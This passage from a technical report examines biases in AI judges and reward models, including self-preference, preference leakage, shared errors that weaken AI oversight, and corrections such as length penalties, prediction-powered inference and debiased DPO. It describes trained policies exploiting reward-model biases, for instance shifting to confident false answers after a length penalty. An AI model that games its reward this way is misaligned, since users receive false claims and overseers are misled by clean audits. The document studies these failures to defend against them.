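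A simple preference for longer messages would not explain the o1 judge's ratings, although it is an obvious possibility because o1's messages averaged 61 words and the assistants' 35. The judge treated two assistants as roughly equal even though one wrote 65 words on average and the other 22. The first had the highest human score, 9.6, and the second scored 7.0.

It is harder to rule out that o1 interprets the rubric differently from the human raters, who settled their disagreements over three rounds of practice that o1 didn't have. If o1 has its own standard for what counts as acknowledging a student's correct work, it will apply that standard both when it writes responses and when it grades them. Its labels will then favour what it already does, which for a developer has the same effect as o1 preferring responses because they are its own.

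*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, September 2026) found only a small family effect. Large versions of three open models, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, compared feedback written by smaller versions of the same models. Compared with the average win rate from the other two judges, the win rate from the judge in the same family was 3.8 points higher for Gemma and 2.6 points higher for Llama, but 2.8 points lower for Qwen.

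The average of the three is about 1.2 points. Even the Gemma figure corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.15 when the answers are close. Differences between unrelated models were just as large. The Gemma judge scored Llama's text 5.1 points lower than the other two judges did, on average. On this evidence, the family effect is no bigger than the ordinary differences between judges.

The two results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things:

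- Chen and colleagues compared the judge with people. Stahl and colleagues compared it with other machine judges, so any liking for machine-written text that all three share cancels out.
- The o1 judge scored its own text against text by humans. The story judges saw only machine-written text, from smaller relatives.
- The o1 judge scored one message at a time. The story judges compared pairs in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order did not count as a win for either side. This pulls the win rates towards 50%, which makes any favouritism look smaller.

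Most preference training resembles the story experiment more closely, because both answers usually come from a model. If both come from the same policy, the judge can't favour one because of its source, but it may still favour the one that sounds more familiar. The August result matters most when a pair contains one human-written and one machine-written answer, or when a developer uses the judge to claim that a policy now writes better than people.

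Human ratings can help test whether a judge favours models from its own family. The panel in the story experiment, which included a Gemma judge, ranked a trained Gemma model above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five people with writing or editing experience then rated some of the same systems, and they also preferred the trained Gemma model, giving it 3.69 out of 5 and Gemini 3.19. Favouritism therefore can't be the whole reason for the panel's ranking.

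### Values from pretraining

A judge can inherit values as well as style. A reward model starts with its base model's associations about what is good, before it sees any preference labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on different base models, using word lists that psychologists associate with particular values. Reward models built on Llama leaned towards agency, which includes achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma leaned towards communion, meaning warmth and connection to others.

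The difference remained when two reward models were trained on identical labels from different starting points, so it can't have come from the labellers. It would hardly matter for the painkiller question. But if a user asks whether to take a promotion that means moving away from elderly parents, both answers may be accurate and well written, and the choice between them depends on these values.

An ordinary audit can easily miss this. If few of its pairs depend on such a choice, the two reward models can have nearly the same agreement rate and still push a policy in different directions. The developer has to write pairs that differ in the value and in little else, then ask the people the policy will serve which answer they prefer. This bias, unlike position bias, has no neutral setting to return to, because every base model starts with some leaning.

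### When the judge is related to the teacher

A judge can favour a policy that was trained on the judge's own outputs. Suppose GPT-4o writes the example answers that a small model learns to imitate, and later judges that model's output. The small model has picked up some of GPT-4o's phrasing, layout and habits of argument, and the judge rewards them. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) named this problem, which can arise when the judge and the model that wrote the examples are the same, when one descends from the other, or when they belong to the same family.

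To test whether a judge favours models trained on its own answers, a developer can train two copies of one base model, one on answers from teacher X and the other on answers from teacher Y. Each teacher then compares the two students' answers. If X's student wins 60% of the time with X as judge and 45% with Y as judge, the 15-point gap comes from the judges, because both judged the same answers. The test doesn't show which judge is closer to human opinion. A third, unrelated judge would help a little with that, and human judges would help more.

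Li and colleagues found that judges favoured their own students but were poor at recognising their students' text, which makes leakage harder to notice than plain self-preference. Hiding the model's name does not prevent leakage, and neither does barring models from judging their own answers.

This bias complicates training a model to imitate a strong model and then training it on preference labels from the same model or a related one. If each pair contains one answer from the teacher or from a policy that imitated it, the label partly reflects how closely that answer resembles the judge's own writing. Preference training then adds more of the teacher's style, and an evaluation that uses the same judge scores this as an improvement.

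Models with no known relation can also make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measures how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. If two judges are each right 80% of the time, accuracy alone predicts 68% agreement, and higher agreement suggests shared mistakes.

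A panel of judges loses much of its value when the judges share errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 90% of the time, and adding more judges would bring it close to 100%. Suppose instead that one pair in ten contains something that fools every judge, while their other mistakes are independent. Each judge can still be right 80% of the time, but the majority of three is right only 87% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 90%. Any two of these judges agree on 82% of pairs, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

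The story experiment shows both the use and the limits of a panel. The majority vote matched human ratings better than any of the three judges did alone. Yet its correlation with people's overall ratings was only 0.38, while a small reward model trained on human ratings of feedback reached 0.43. (The people didn't agree with each other very well either, so neither figure could have been very high.)

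Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. A strong model also gained more from a weaker model's labels when their mistakes were less alike. A weak judge that makes different mistakes may therefore be more useful than its accuracy suggests. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

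### Fixing one bias can feed another

The natural response to a list of errors is to fix them one at a time. A developer who finds a length bias can subtract it from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g\,\phi(x,y)$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature, such as length, and $g$ is how much the reward depends on it in a set of test answers. But the policy trains on everything that remains in $r'$, including biases that nobody has measured.

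The painkiller example shows how this goes wrong if we add answer C, a two-sentence answer that states flatly that paracetamol protects the stomach from ibuprofen. The judge gives A a reward of 0, B a reward of 0.5 for its length and layout, and C a reward of 0.2 for its confident tone. The reference policy produces each answer a third of the time, and the KL penalty $\beta$ is 0.1. According to the formula for the best policy, the trained policy produces B 95% of the time and C 5%.

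The developer now removes exactly the length bonus of 1.0, which lowers B to −0.5. The judge now ranks A and B as people do, and an audit of such pairs would find no remaining error. But the trained policy writes C, which makes the false claim in fewer words, 88% of the time and A 12%. The user therefore gets the false claim about as often as before.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and in May 2026 they reported a case of it in actual training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with the Skywork reward model that favours triple spaces, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each answer's reward for every 100 tokens of length. They trained four policies at each setting,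 and the table gives the averages.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia in the model's own words | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model states | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer carries more stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

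The penalty had the intended effect on length, and a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called it a success. On trivia, however, the policy with the highest penalty was wrong far more often, and its stated confidence was slightly higher. The policies trained without a penalty showed neither change, so the penalty caused the damage, rather than preference training in general.

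Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. A plausible mechanism is that a length penalty and a reward model's bias towards confidence both push the policy to drop phrases such as "probably" and "check with a pharmacist". Hedging takes words, and earlier studies found that reward models score an answer higher when it comes with a higher confidence figure, and that they can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

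The evidence for the damage is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. From no penalty to the highest penalty, stated confidence rose by 4 points and trivia accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from more wrong answers. The experiment didn't test whether the reward model was rewarding the trained policies for sounding confident. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

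Perhaps a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens was too large. At 4 points, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within the noise. Lamparth and colleagues use the word "overcorrection" for a fix that makes answers worse without changing another bias. They reject that description here because confidence did change, but it rose by only 4 points, so this case is hard to distinguish from overcorrection.

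Penalising length might also reward flattery. In 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, the answers that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training runs, though, the policies didn't give in to a user's objections significantly more often as the length penalty rose. They may have had little room to get worse, since before training the model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers when a user pushed back.

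### Why a clean audit doesn't settle it

The invented answer C went unnoticed because the audit contained only answers like A and B. A larger audit of the same kind can't solve this in general. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true reward of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the judge, the correction and the audit answers the same and changes only the reference policy. Every possible audit score stays the same, but the outcome of training ranges from clean success to harm.

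They also prove that comparing the policies trained before and after the correction is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This is unsurprising, because they define the outcomes by how those two policies differ. The proof also assumes that the developer has already done the hard part, which is to learn the true reward and list the right features to watch.

A second experiment shows the gap between audit and outcome in published methods. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a smooth curve of reward against length across all the answers in a pool and subtracts it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) instead finds a direction inside the reward model that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. Lamparth and colleagues applied both to the five reward models from the length test. Each figure below is the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same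 open-ended prompt:

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Curve subtracted | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 |

The curve did very well by its own standard, cutting the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, it turned three mild preferences for long answers into preferences for short ones, two of which were stronger than the original bias. On school maths problems, it left all five models preferring longer answers.

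They then had each corrected reward model pick the best of 64 answers and compared its picks with those of the uncorrected model. The picks from the curve method won between 48% and 51% of comparisons on open-ended prompts, so the method mostly brought no improvement there. With the Allen Institute's model, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction improved the picks on open-ended prompts for four of the five models, by 1.5 to 4.4 points, and made them worse for the fifth.

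That comparison is a little unfair to the curve. Three of the researchers also developed the rival method, which has an advantage because it was designed to compare answers to the same prompt, as the test does. They also ran the curve at a fixed strength, weaker than the setting that gave its developers their best benchmark result. Still, both methods made the picks of the Allen Institute's model worse on open-ended prompts. It was the only one of the five models with no initial preference for long answers, so a developer should check that a bias exists before removing it.

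Correcting several biases at once leaves the policy fewer to exploit, but it can still exploit a feature that nobody included. The correction can also remove information about what people actually prefer. In one earlier study of two length corrections, the reward models' failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. A developer can try a quarter or half of the correction first, to see whether answers improve before a stronger correction makes them worse.

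After each fix, the developer needs to collect fresh answers from a policy trained or selected with the corrected reward. The developer should measure at least the answers' length, confidence and flattery, and assess their quality independently of the same judge. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing at least two reference policies of different origin, since the same correction can help one and harm another. They reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out substitution. Thirteen didn't measure the effect on a policy's answers, and none checked whether those answers became more confident.

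## Correcting a judge with a small set of human labels

A judge's systematic error doesn't shrink as the judge labels more pairs, but a developer who measures the error can subtract it. Suppose the judge compares 10,000 pairs of answers, one from a new policy and one from the reference policy, and gives the new policy a win rate of 62%. People and the judge both label another 500 pairs. The judge picks the new policy's answer in 61% of these pairs, and people pick it in 54%. The judge overrates the new policy by 7 points, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

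Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If $s$ is a person's verdict on a pair (1 when the policy wins, 0 when it loses) and $\tilde s$ is the judge's, the corrected win rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge only}}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{shared pairs}}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

with $N$ = 10,000 and $n$ = 500. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, and the developer doesn't need to know whether length, tone or something else caused the error. But the shared pairs have to be a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the large set. If they contain an older policy's answers, the developer has measured the judge's error on the older policy.

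### How much the judge adds

A corrected estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. Suppose the judge and the people disagree on 149 of the 500 shared pairs, which is about 70% agreement. On 92 of them the judge credits the policy with a win that people gave to its opponent, and on 57 it does the reverse. The net error is 35 pairs, or 7%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Sampling error in the 10,000 other verdicts raises the corrected estimate's standard error to 2.5 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a win rate of 54% with a standard error of 2.2 points, so adding the 10,000 machine labels makes the estimate slightly less precise.

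When wins and losses are equally common and the judge favours neither side overall, a single human label has a variance of 0.25. The difference between the human label and the judge's label has a variance equal to the disagreement rate. Plain subtraction therefore reduces variance only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer than 25% of pairs.

A better estimate gives the corrected figure a weight $\lambda$ and the human-only figure the remaining $1-\lambda$. The best weight is

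$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

In the example it comes to 0.39, which gives a win rate of 54.4% and a standard error of 2.1 points. So the judge helps a little after all. With balanced labels and an unlimited supply of machine labels, the variance falls by the square of the correlation between the two sets of verdicts:

| Agreement with people | Fall in variance | 500 human labels do the work of |
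|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 521 |
| 70% | 16% | 595 |
| 80% | 36% | 781 |
| 85% | 49% | 980 |
| 90% | 64% | 1,389 |

Most of the agreement rates earlier in this report fall between 60% and 80%.

### The limit on any correction

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that no formula can beat the weighted estimate if the verdicts are binary, the human labels cover a random sample, and the estimate has to be right on average. Under these conditions, machine labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$, however many machine labels there are, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

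The better-known result, that a judge "won't beat twice the data", also requires the judge to agree with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. For example, a policy might give acceptable answers to 85% of prompts, and a judge might agree with people on 80% of the answers. When the condition holds, $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best double the effective number of human labels. The condition is meant to describe a new model that is better than its judge on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering.

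The worked example does not meet this condition, because the policy's win rate of 54% is below the agreement rate of 70%. The general ceiling still applies, and here it is 1.19, much lower than two. Comparisons between similar policies will usually be like this, because their win rates are near 50%.

High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that a judge is useful either. If a policy is right 95% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct will agree with the labels 95% of the time but add no information to the estimate.

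Dorner and colleagues also calculated the ceiling for real models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, they marked one model's answers against another's. On MT-Bench, they compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with those of experts. The ceiling stayed below two in every case except when the best models of 2024 marked Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts consistently helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, it raised the ceiling slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, but not for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge. The proofs don't depend on these models, which are now old.

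The factor of two does not always apply. Agreement can exceed the policy's own success rate if judging is much easier than answering, or if a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. Comparing answers is often easier than writing them, so the condition that agreement does not exceed this rate may fail quite often for preferences, though it probably holds for specialist questions like the painkiller one.

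### A separate correction for each policy

If a developer measures a 7-point error on one policy, subtracting 7 points from the next policy's score can give a badly wrong result. Suppose a judge answers 84 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. A model that gets those 84 and 6 others right scores 94, because its 10 mistakes match the judge's. A perfect model scores 84. Dorner and colleagues prove that such a key exactly reverses the order of models that are all strictly better than the judge.

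*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing two models is less reliable than scoring one, because a correction may hold for one model and not the other. The safe course is to collect human labels on each model's answers, which is expensive. With 500 labels per model and a standard error of 2.1 points on each score, the scores have to differ by almost 6 points before the developer can be confident that one model is better.

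Some methods correct the judge's two error rates instead of its average error. In the example, the judge recognises 213 of the 270 wins that people awarded (79%) and wrongly awards a win on 92 of the 230 losses (40%). If those rates hold on the large set, a true win rate of 56.6% would produce the observed 62%. Correcting for the average error gives 55% instead, because it assumes that the average error stays the same on the large set, rather than the two rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses both rates in its estimate and has a version for judges whose reliability varies between kinds of answer.

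A developer could also pay for a better judge. In ranking tests, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that correcting a cheap judge cost less for most levels of accuracy. With a Llama judge, its method raised the share of the 10 best items found, out of 100 items, from 60% to 80%. In the cost comparison, only the frontier judge found all the best items, for about 42 cents.

### Correcting the training loss

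So far the correction has applied to a measurement, but training has to be corrected too. Adding a few human labels to the judge's doesn't remove the bias, because the judge's labels outnumber them. In the painkiller example, people choose the short, correct answer A 62% of the time and the length-biased judge chooses it 38% of the time, so a policy trained on the mixed labels would still learn to prefer B.

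Debiased DPO (DDPO), which Xia and colleagues proposed in February 2026, applies the subtraction to the training loss instead. Let $\ell(\pi;z)$ be the ordinary DPO loss on one pair with label $z$, let $z_j$ be a person's label, and let $\tilde z_j$ be the judge's. Then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DDPO}}=\frac1N\sum_{\text{judge only}}\ell(\pi;\tilde z_i)-\frac1n\sum_{\text{shared pairs}}w_j\big[\ell(\pi;\tilde z_j)-\ell(\pi;z_j)\big]$$

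The term in square brackets is the residual. If the judge and the person agree, it is zero and the pair changes nothing. If the judge picked B and the person picked A, the residual simplifies to $h$, the policy's implied reward for A minus its implied reward for B. The loss subtracts the residual, so it falls as $h$ rises, and training pushes the policy towards A.

For the painkiller pair, the judge's labels alone would put the minimum of the loss at 38% for A. People choose A 24 percentage points more often than the judge does, so the residual term moves the minimum to 62%, exactly the human rate. With 500 shared pairs and 10,000 others, each pair on which people and the judge disagree counts as much as 20 machine-labelled ones, so a small human set can outweigh a large biased one.

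That leverage also makes the method sensitive to noise. Suppose the shared set contains only five pairs of this kind. On four of them the judge picked B and the person picked A, and on the fifth they agreed. The correction is then 80 points and the target is 118%, which no policy can reach. The ordinary DPO loss flattens out as the policy comes to agree with a label, but the residual term never pushes less strongly, so training on such pairs continues until something else stops it.

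### When the human labels come from other answers

The weight $w_j$ allows for human labels on answers that another model wrote:

$$w(y_1,y_2\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the machine-labelled answers, and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ is the one that wrote the human-labelled answers. If $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is three times as likely as $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ to write each of the two answers in a pair, the pair counts nine times. This weighting makes an old human dataset look more like the new one.

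Such weights can become very large for long answers. A model that is 5% more likely to choose each token of a 100-token answer is about 130 times more likely to write the whole answer. For a pair of such answers, the weight is over 17,000, so that one pair outweighs the rest.

Xia and colleagues rule this out by assumption. Their guarantee for DDPO requires the weights and the reference policy's probabilities to stay above some minimum $c$, and the inverse of $c$ enters the bound. It also requires that the policy can represent the true human reward under the Bradley-Terry model, and that the set of possible policies has a limited complexity $v$. If the judge and people disagree at rate $\nu$, the reward lost relative to the best policy is at most of the order

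$$\frac{1}{\beta c}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right)$$

The last term is the error added by estimating the weights badly. The middle term shrinks with the disagreement rate, but the bound leaves out constant factors that matter here, so a rate of 30% doesn't necessarily make each human label worth more than three. In the win-rate example, the error also shrank with the disagreement rate, but at 30% it was still larger than the error from using the human labels alone. On hard questions, the rate can't get close to zero because people disagree with one another.

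### Correcting the win rate during training

The second method from Xia and colleagues, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It builds on IPO, which maximises the chance that people prefer the policy's answer to the reference policy's, minus the usual KL penalty. At each step the current policy writes an answer $Y$ to every prompt, the reference policy writes two, $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$, and the judge gives the probability $\tilde g$ that $Y$ is better than each. The corrected win rate is

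$$\hat P(\pi)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\big[\tilde g(Y_i,Y_i^{(1)})+\tilde g(Y_i,Y_i^{(2)})\big]-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_j(\tilde z_j-z_j)(u_j-u_j')$$

$$u_j=\frac{\pi(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2)},\qquad u_j'=\frac{\pi(y_2)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2)}$$

A label is 1 if it favours $y_1$ and 0 if it favours $y_2$. All the probabilities are for the same prompt. In the weight $u$, $y_1$ is the policy's answer and $y_2$ is the reference policy's, and the roles are swapped in $u'$.

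Suppose the human-labelled pairs came from the reference policy. When training starts, the policy is identical to the reference, so $u$ and $u'$ are both 1 and the correction is zero. Later, on a pair where the judge picked B and the person picked A, the policy writes B twice as often as the reference does and A half as often. Then $u-u'$ is −1.5, and the formula subtracts $0.75/n$ from the estimated win rate. The correction grows as the policy drifts towards the answers that the judge overrates, which is when the developer needs it. The drawback is that the judge has to run throughout training.

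DIPO's conditions are somewhat weaker. The human-labelled answers must cover what the policy and the reference policy write, with no extreme ratios, and the best policy must be among those that training can reach. Errors in the judge and in the model of who wrote the human-labelled answers affect the result largely through their product, which is 1% if each error is 10%. Xia and colleagues also prove that with many machine labels the estimate is as precise as any can be. But that proof requires the judge's error to vanish as the data grow, so it doesn't cover a judge with a permanent bias towards headings.

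### What the experiments tested

In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues made the "machine" labels by flipping 40% of the correct labels at random. They then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. The policies were small, with 125 million parameters for film reviews and 1.5 billion for summaries and dialogue.

The table shows win rates at a low temperature, which makes answers less random. For film reviews, the policy wins if a sentiment classifier scores its text as more positive than the starting model's. For the other tasks, it wins if a language model picks its answer over the one in the dataset.

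| Method and task | Before training | Mixed labels | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, film reviews | – | 84% | 93% | 96% |
| DDPO, summaries | 48% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| DDPO, dialogue | 44% | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| DDPO, dialogue, real judge | 48% | 72% | 79% | 84% |
| DIPO, film reviews | – | 80% | 87% | 96% |
| DIPO, summaries | 53% | 66% | 72% | 85% |
| DIPO, dialogue | 49% | 57% | 60% | 65% |
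| DIPO, summaries, real judge | 56% | 78% | 79% | 84% |

The corrected policies beat the mixed ones every time, and DDPO often came close to the result with all labels correct. At higher temperatures, it did slightly better than that result on summaries and dialogue, probably by luck.

However, six of the eight rows use random flips, which favour no particular kind of answer, so they test noise rather than bias. The other two use a real judge and are more relevant. In the DDPO row, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters was the judge and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen stood in for people; they agreed 62% of the time. In the DIPO row, the larger Qwen was the judge and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b stood in for people; they agreed 78% of the time. The stand-in also marked the final answers. None of these experiments used real human labels to correct a real judge.

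A more important omission is a comparison with a policy trained only on the correct fifth of the labels. Without it, the results can't show whether the machine labels were worth using. A judge that agrees with people 60% of the time adds almost nothing to a win-rate estimate, and plain subtraction with such a judge is considerably less precise than using the human labels alone, though training may behave differently. The results do show that mixing the two kinds of label blindly is a mistake.

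The evidence for DIPO is weaker still. Sampled IPO, an earlier method that trains on a fixed dataset and has no correction term, beat it in four of seven comparisons. A variant called DIPO+ adds a win rate estimated from the human labels alone, much like the weighted estimate above, and it improved on DIPO in all seven. On summaries it reached 78% against DIPO's 72%. This gain is consistent with the arithmetic for a poor judge, but part of it may come from a weaker KL penalty, because adding a second win rate to the objective halves the penalty's relative strength unless $\beta$ also doubles.

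### Undoing a known rate of random flips

If the errors really are random and the developer knows their rate $\varepsilon$, no shared pairs are needed. The following loss equals, on average, the loss with correct labels:

$$\ell_\varepsilon=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\text{label as given})-\varepsilon\,\ell(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a version of DPO for preference labels that are flipped at a rate $\varepsilon$. The paper proves that the trained policy's shortfall is of the order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of policy parameters and $n$ the number of labelled pairs. At a flip rate of 40%, the first factor is 5, and offsetting it takes 25 times as many labels. In tests on film reviews and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the robust version did better than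 ordinary DPO.

Correcting for random flips makes the estimate worse when the judge's errors are systematic. Suppose the judge prefers A 38% of the time. A developer who assumes that 20% of the labels were flipped at random would infer a true preference of (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 30%, and the policy would move further towards B. Correcting for any flip rate below 50% leaves the same answer ahead.

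*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) does not require a known rate of bad labels. It adds a setting, $\beta'$, that controls how much each pair counts in training, and the best value may vary from task to task. Methods like this need bad labels to stand out from the good ones. If a judge overrates every long answer, the bad labels are consistent with one another and so are harder to distinguish from good ones.

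### Sending only some pairs to people

A small set of human labels corrects more errors if it covers the pairs that the judge is likely to get wrong. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 pairs are easy and 3,000 are hard. The judge is right on 90% of the easy pairs and 55% of the hard ones, while people are right on 90% and 75%. If people label a random 3,000 pairs and the judge labels the rest, about 81% of all labels are right. If people label the 3,000 hard pairs instead, 85.5% are right, at the same cost. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), *RLTHF* (2025) and *Skywork-Reward-V2* all use roughly this approach, giving the harder pairs to people and the rest to models.

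Developers need a way to tell which pairs are hard enough to send to people. The judge's own uncertainty is the easiest signal to obtain, but confidence weighting already gives uncertain pairs less weight, so routing by uncertainty catches the errors that would have done the least damage. It misses confident errors, such as when a length-biased judge picks B as the better painkiller answer with high confidence and the pair never reaches a person. A developer can guard against this by also sending people a random sample of the pairs that look easy.

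Routing can also bias the subtraction described at the start of this section. If people see mostly hard pairs, the judge's measured error will be larger than its error on the whole dataset. To correct for this, the developer has to weight each human-labelled pair by the inverse of its chance of selection. If half the hard pairs and one in twenty easy pairs go to people, each hard pair counts twice and each easy pair counts twenty times.

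Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, choose pairs for variety instead of difficulty. Their policy, built on Llama 2 7B, writes four answers to each prompt. An algorithm then picks a subset so that every remaining item is close to a chosen one in the model's internal representation. An expert scores the subset, and a small judge learns from these scores and then scores everything else. The best and worst answers to each prompt become a pair for DPO. In principle, the subset can include kinds of answer that a judge gets wrong with high confidence, because the selection doesn't depend on confidence.

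With 1,700 expert scores, the judge could label about 15,000 pairs. Training on these pairs raised the policy's results by a little over 1% on a chat benchmark and on MMLU, compared with less than 0.1% from using the expert scores directly. Choosing examples for variety instead of at random added about half a point on MMLU. These gains are small, and because the expert was GPT, it's unclear how far they would carry over to human labels.

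### When a judge's labels reduce the need for expert ones

All these methods assume that the judge's labels contain useful information. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) set out conditions under which they provably do. In their example, advice from an experienced doctor is scarce, but advice from a student doctor is plentiful. Two patients report headaches every morning. The student blames stress and suggests painkillers, while the experienced doctor orders a blood test because morning headaches can be a sign of something serious.

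The student is consistently wrong in the same way about both patients. Someone who knows the student's habits could correct this by ordering the test whenever the student gives this advice for this group of patients. Learning that rule takes only a handful of expert cases, far fewer than learning medicine from the expert alone would take.

For this to work, Zhu and colleagues require four things of a policy that has learned from the proxy (here, the student):

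- It gives two prompts the same distribution of answers exactly when the expert would.
- Every distribution of answers that the expert might give is one that the proxy policy gives to some prompt, even if it is the wrong prompt.
- A small number $D$ of coordinates is enough to describe all these distributions.
- Prompts that get similar answers from the proxy policy also get similar answers from the expert.

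Training then has two stages. The developer first trains the whole policy with DPO on the plentiful proxy labels. One part of this policy compresses the prompt into $D$ coordinates, and another turns the coordinates into an answer. The developer then freezes both parts and inserts a small adapter between them, which learns from the expert labels to move each prompt's coordinates to where the expert would put them. Training on both sets of labels at once would, as with mixing, produce a policy close to the student's.

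The number of expert labels that suffices grows very fast with the number of coordinates, $D$. Ignoring a logarithm, halving the tolerated error multiplies the number of labels by about $2^{D+2}$, which is 32 for three coordinates and 4,096 for ten. Without the proxy, the exponent depends on the dimension of a general-purpose representation of the prompt, which can be in the thousands. Real training runs need far fewer labels than these bounds, so little can be inferred from them about how many labels the proxy saves. Both are also upper bounds on the number of labels needed, and the proof doesn't show that learning from the expert alone requires the larger number. The preprint contains no experiments.

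The conditions are more useful for choosing a judge. Zhu and colleagues think that a student doctor might meet them but that crowdworkers with no medical training would not. Systematic errors don't rule a judge out if it still distinguishes the cases an expert would. Suppose one user asks about taking ibuprofen with paracetamol and another about taking it with warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous to combine with ibuprofen. If the judge prefers the same reassuring answer in both cases, the policy learns to treat the two questions alike, and no adapter working on the policy's output can tell them apart. A pharmacist could write a few dozen such pairs of questions in an afternoon, and the developer could check whether the judge's preferred answers differ before paying for any expert labels.

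## Turning written criteria into a score

A rubric records the reasons for a judgement, which a preference label leaves out. For each prompt, someone writes a list of criteria and gives each one a weight, positive for a quality and negative for a fault. A judge then reads a single answer and decides, yes or no, whether each criterion holds. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to educational testing.

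To combine the verdicts, let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge says it holds and 0 if not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this formula:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns the weight of every quality it has and of every fault it avoids, and the total becomes a share of the maximum. Here are the two painkiller answers, marked on four criteria:

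| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on taking the two together | 5 | yes: 5 | yes: 5 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 3 | no: 0 | yes: 3 |
| Readable | 2 | yes: 2 | yes: 2 |
| Contains a false claim | −4 | no: 4 | yes: 0 |
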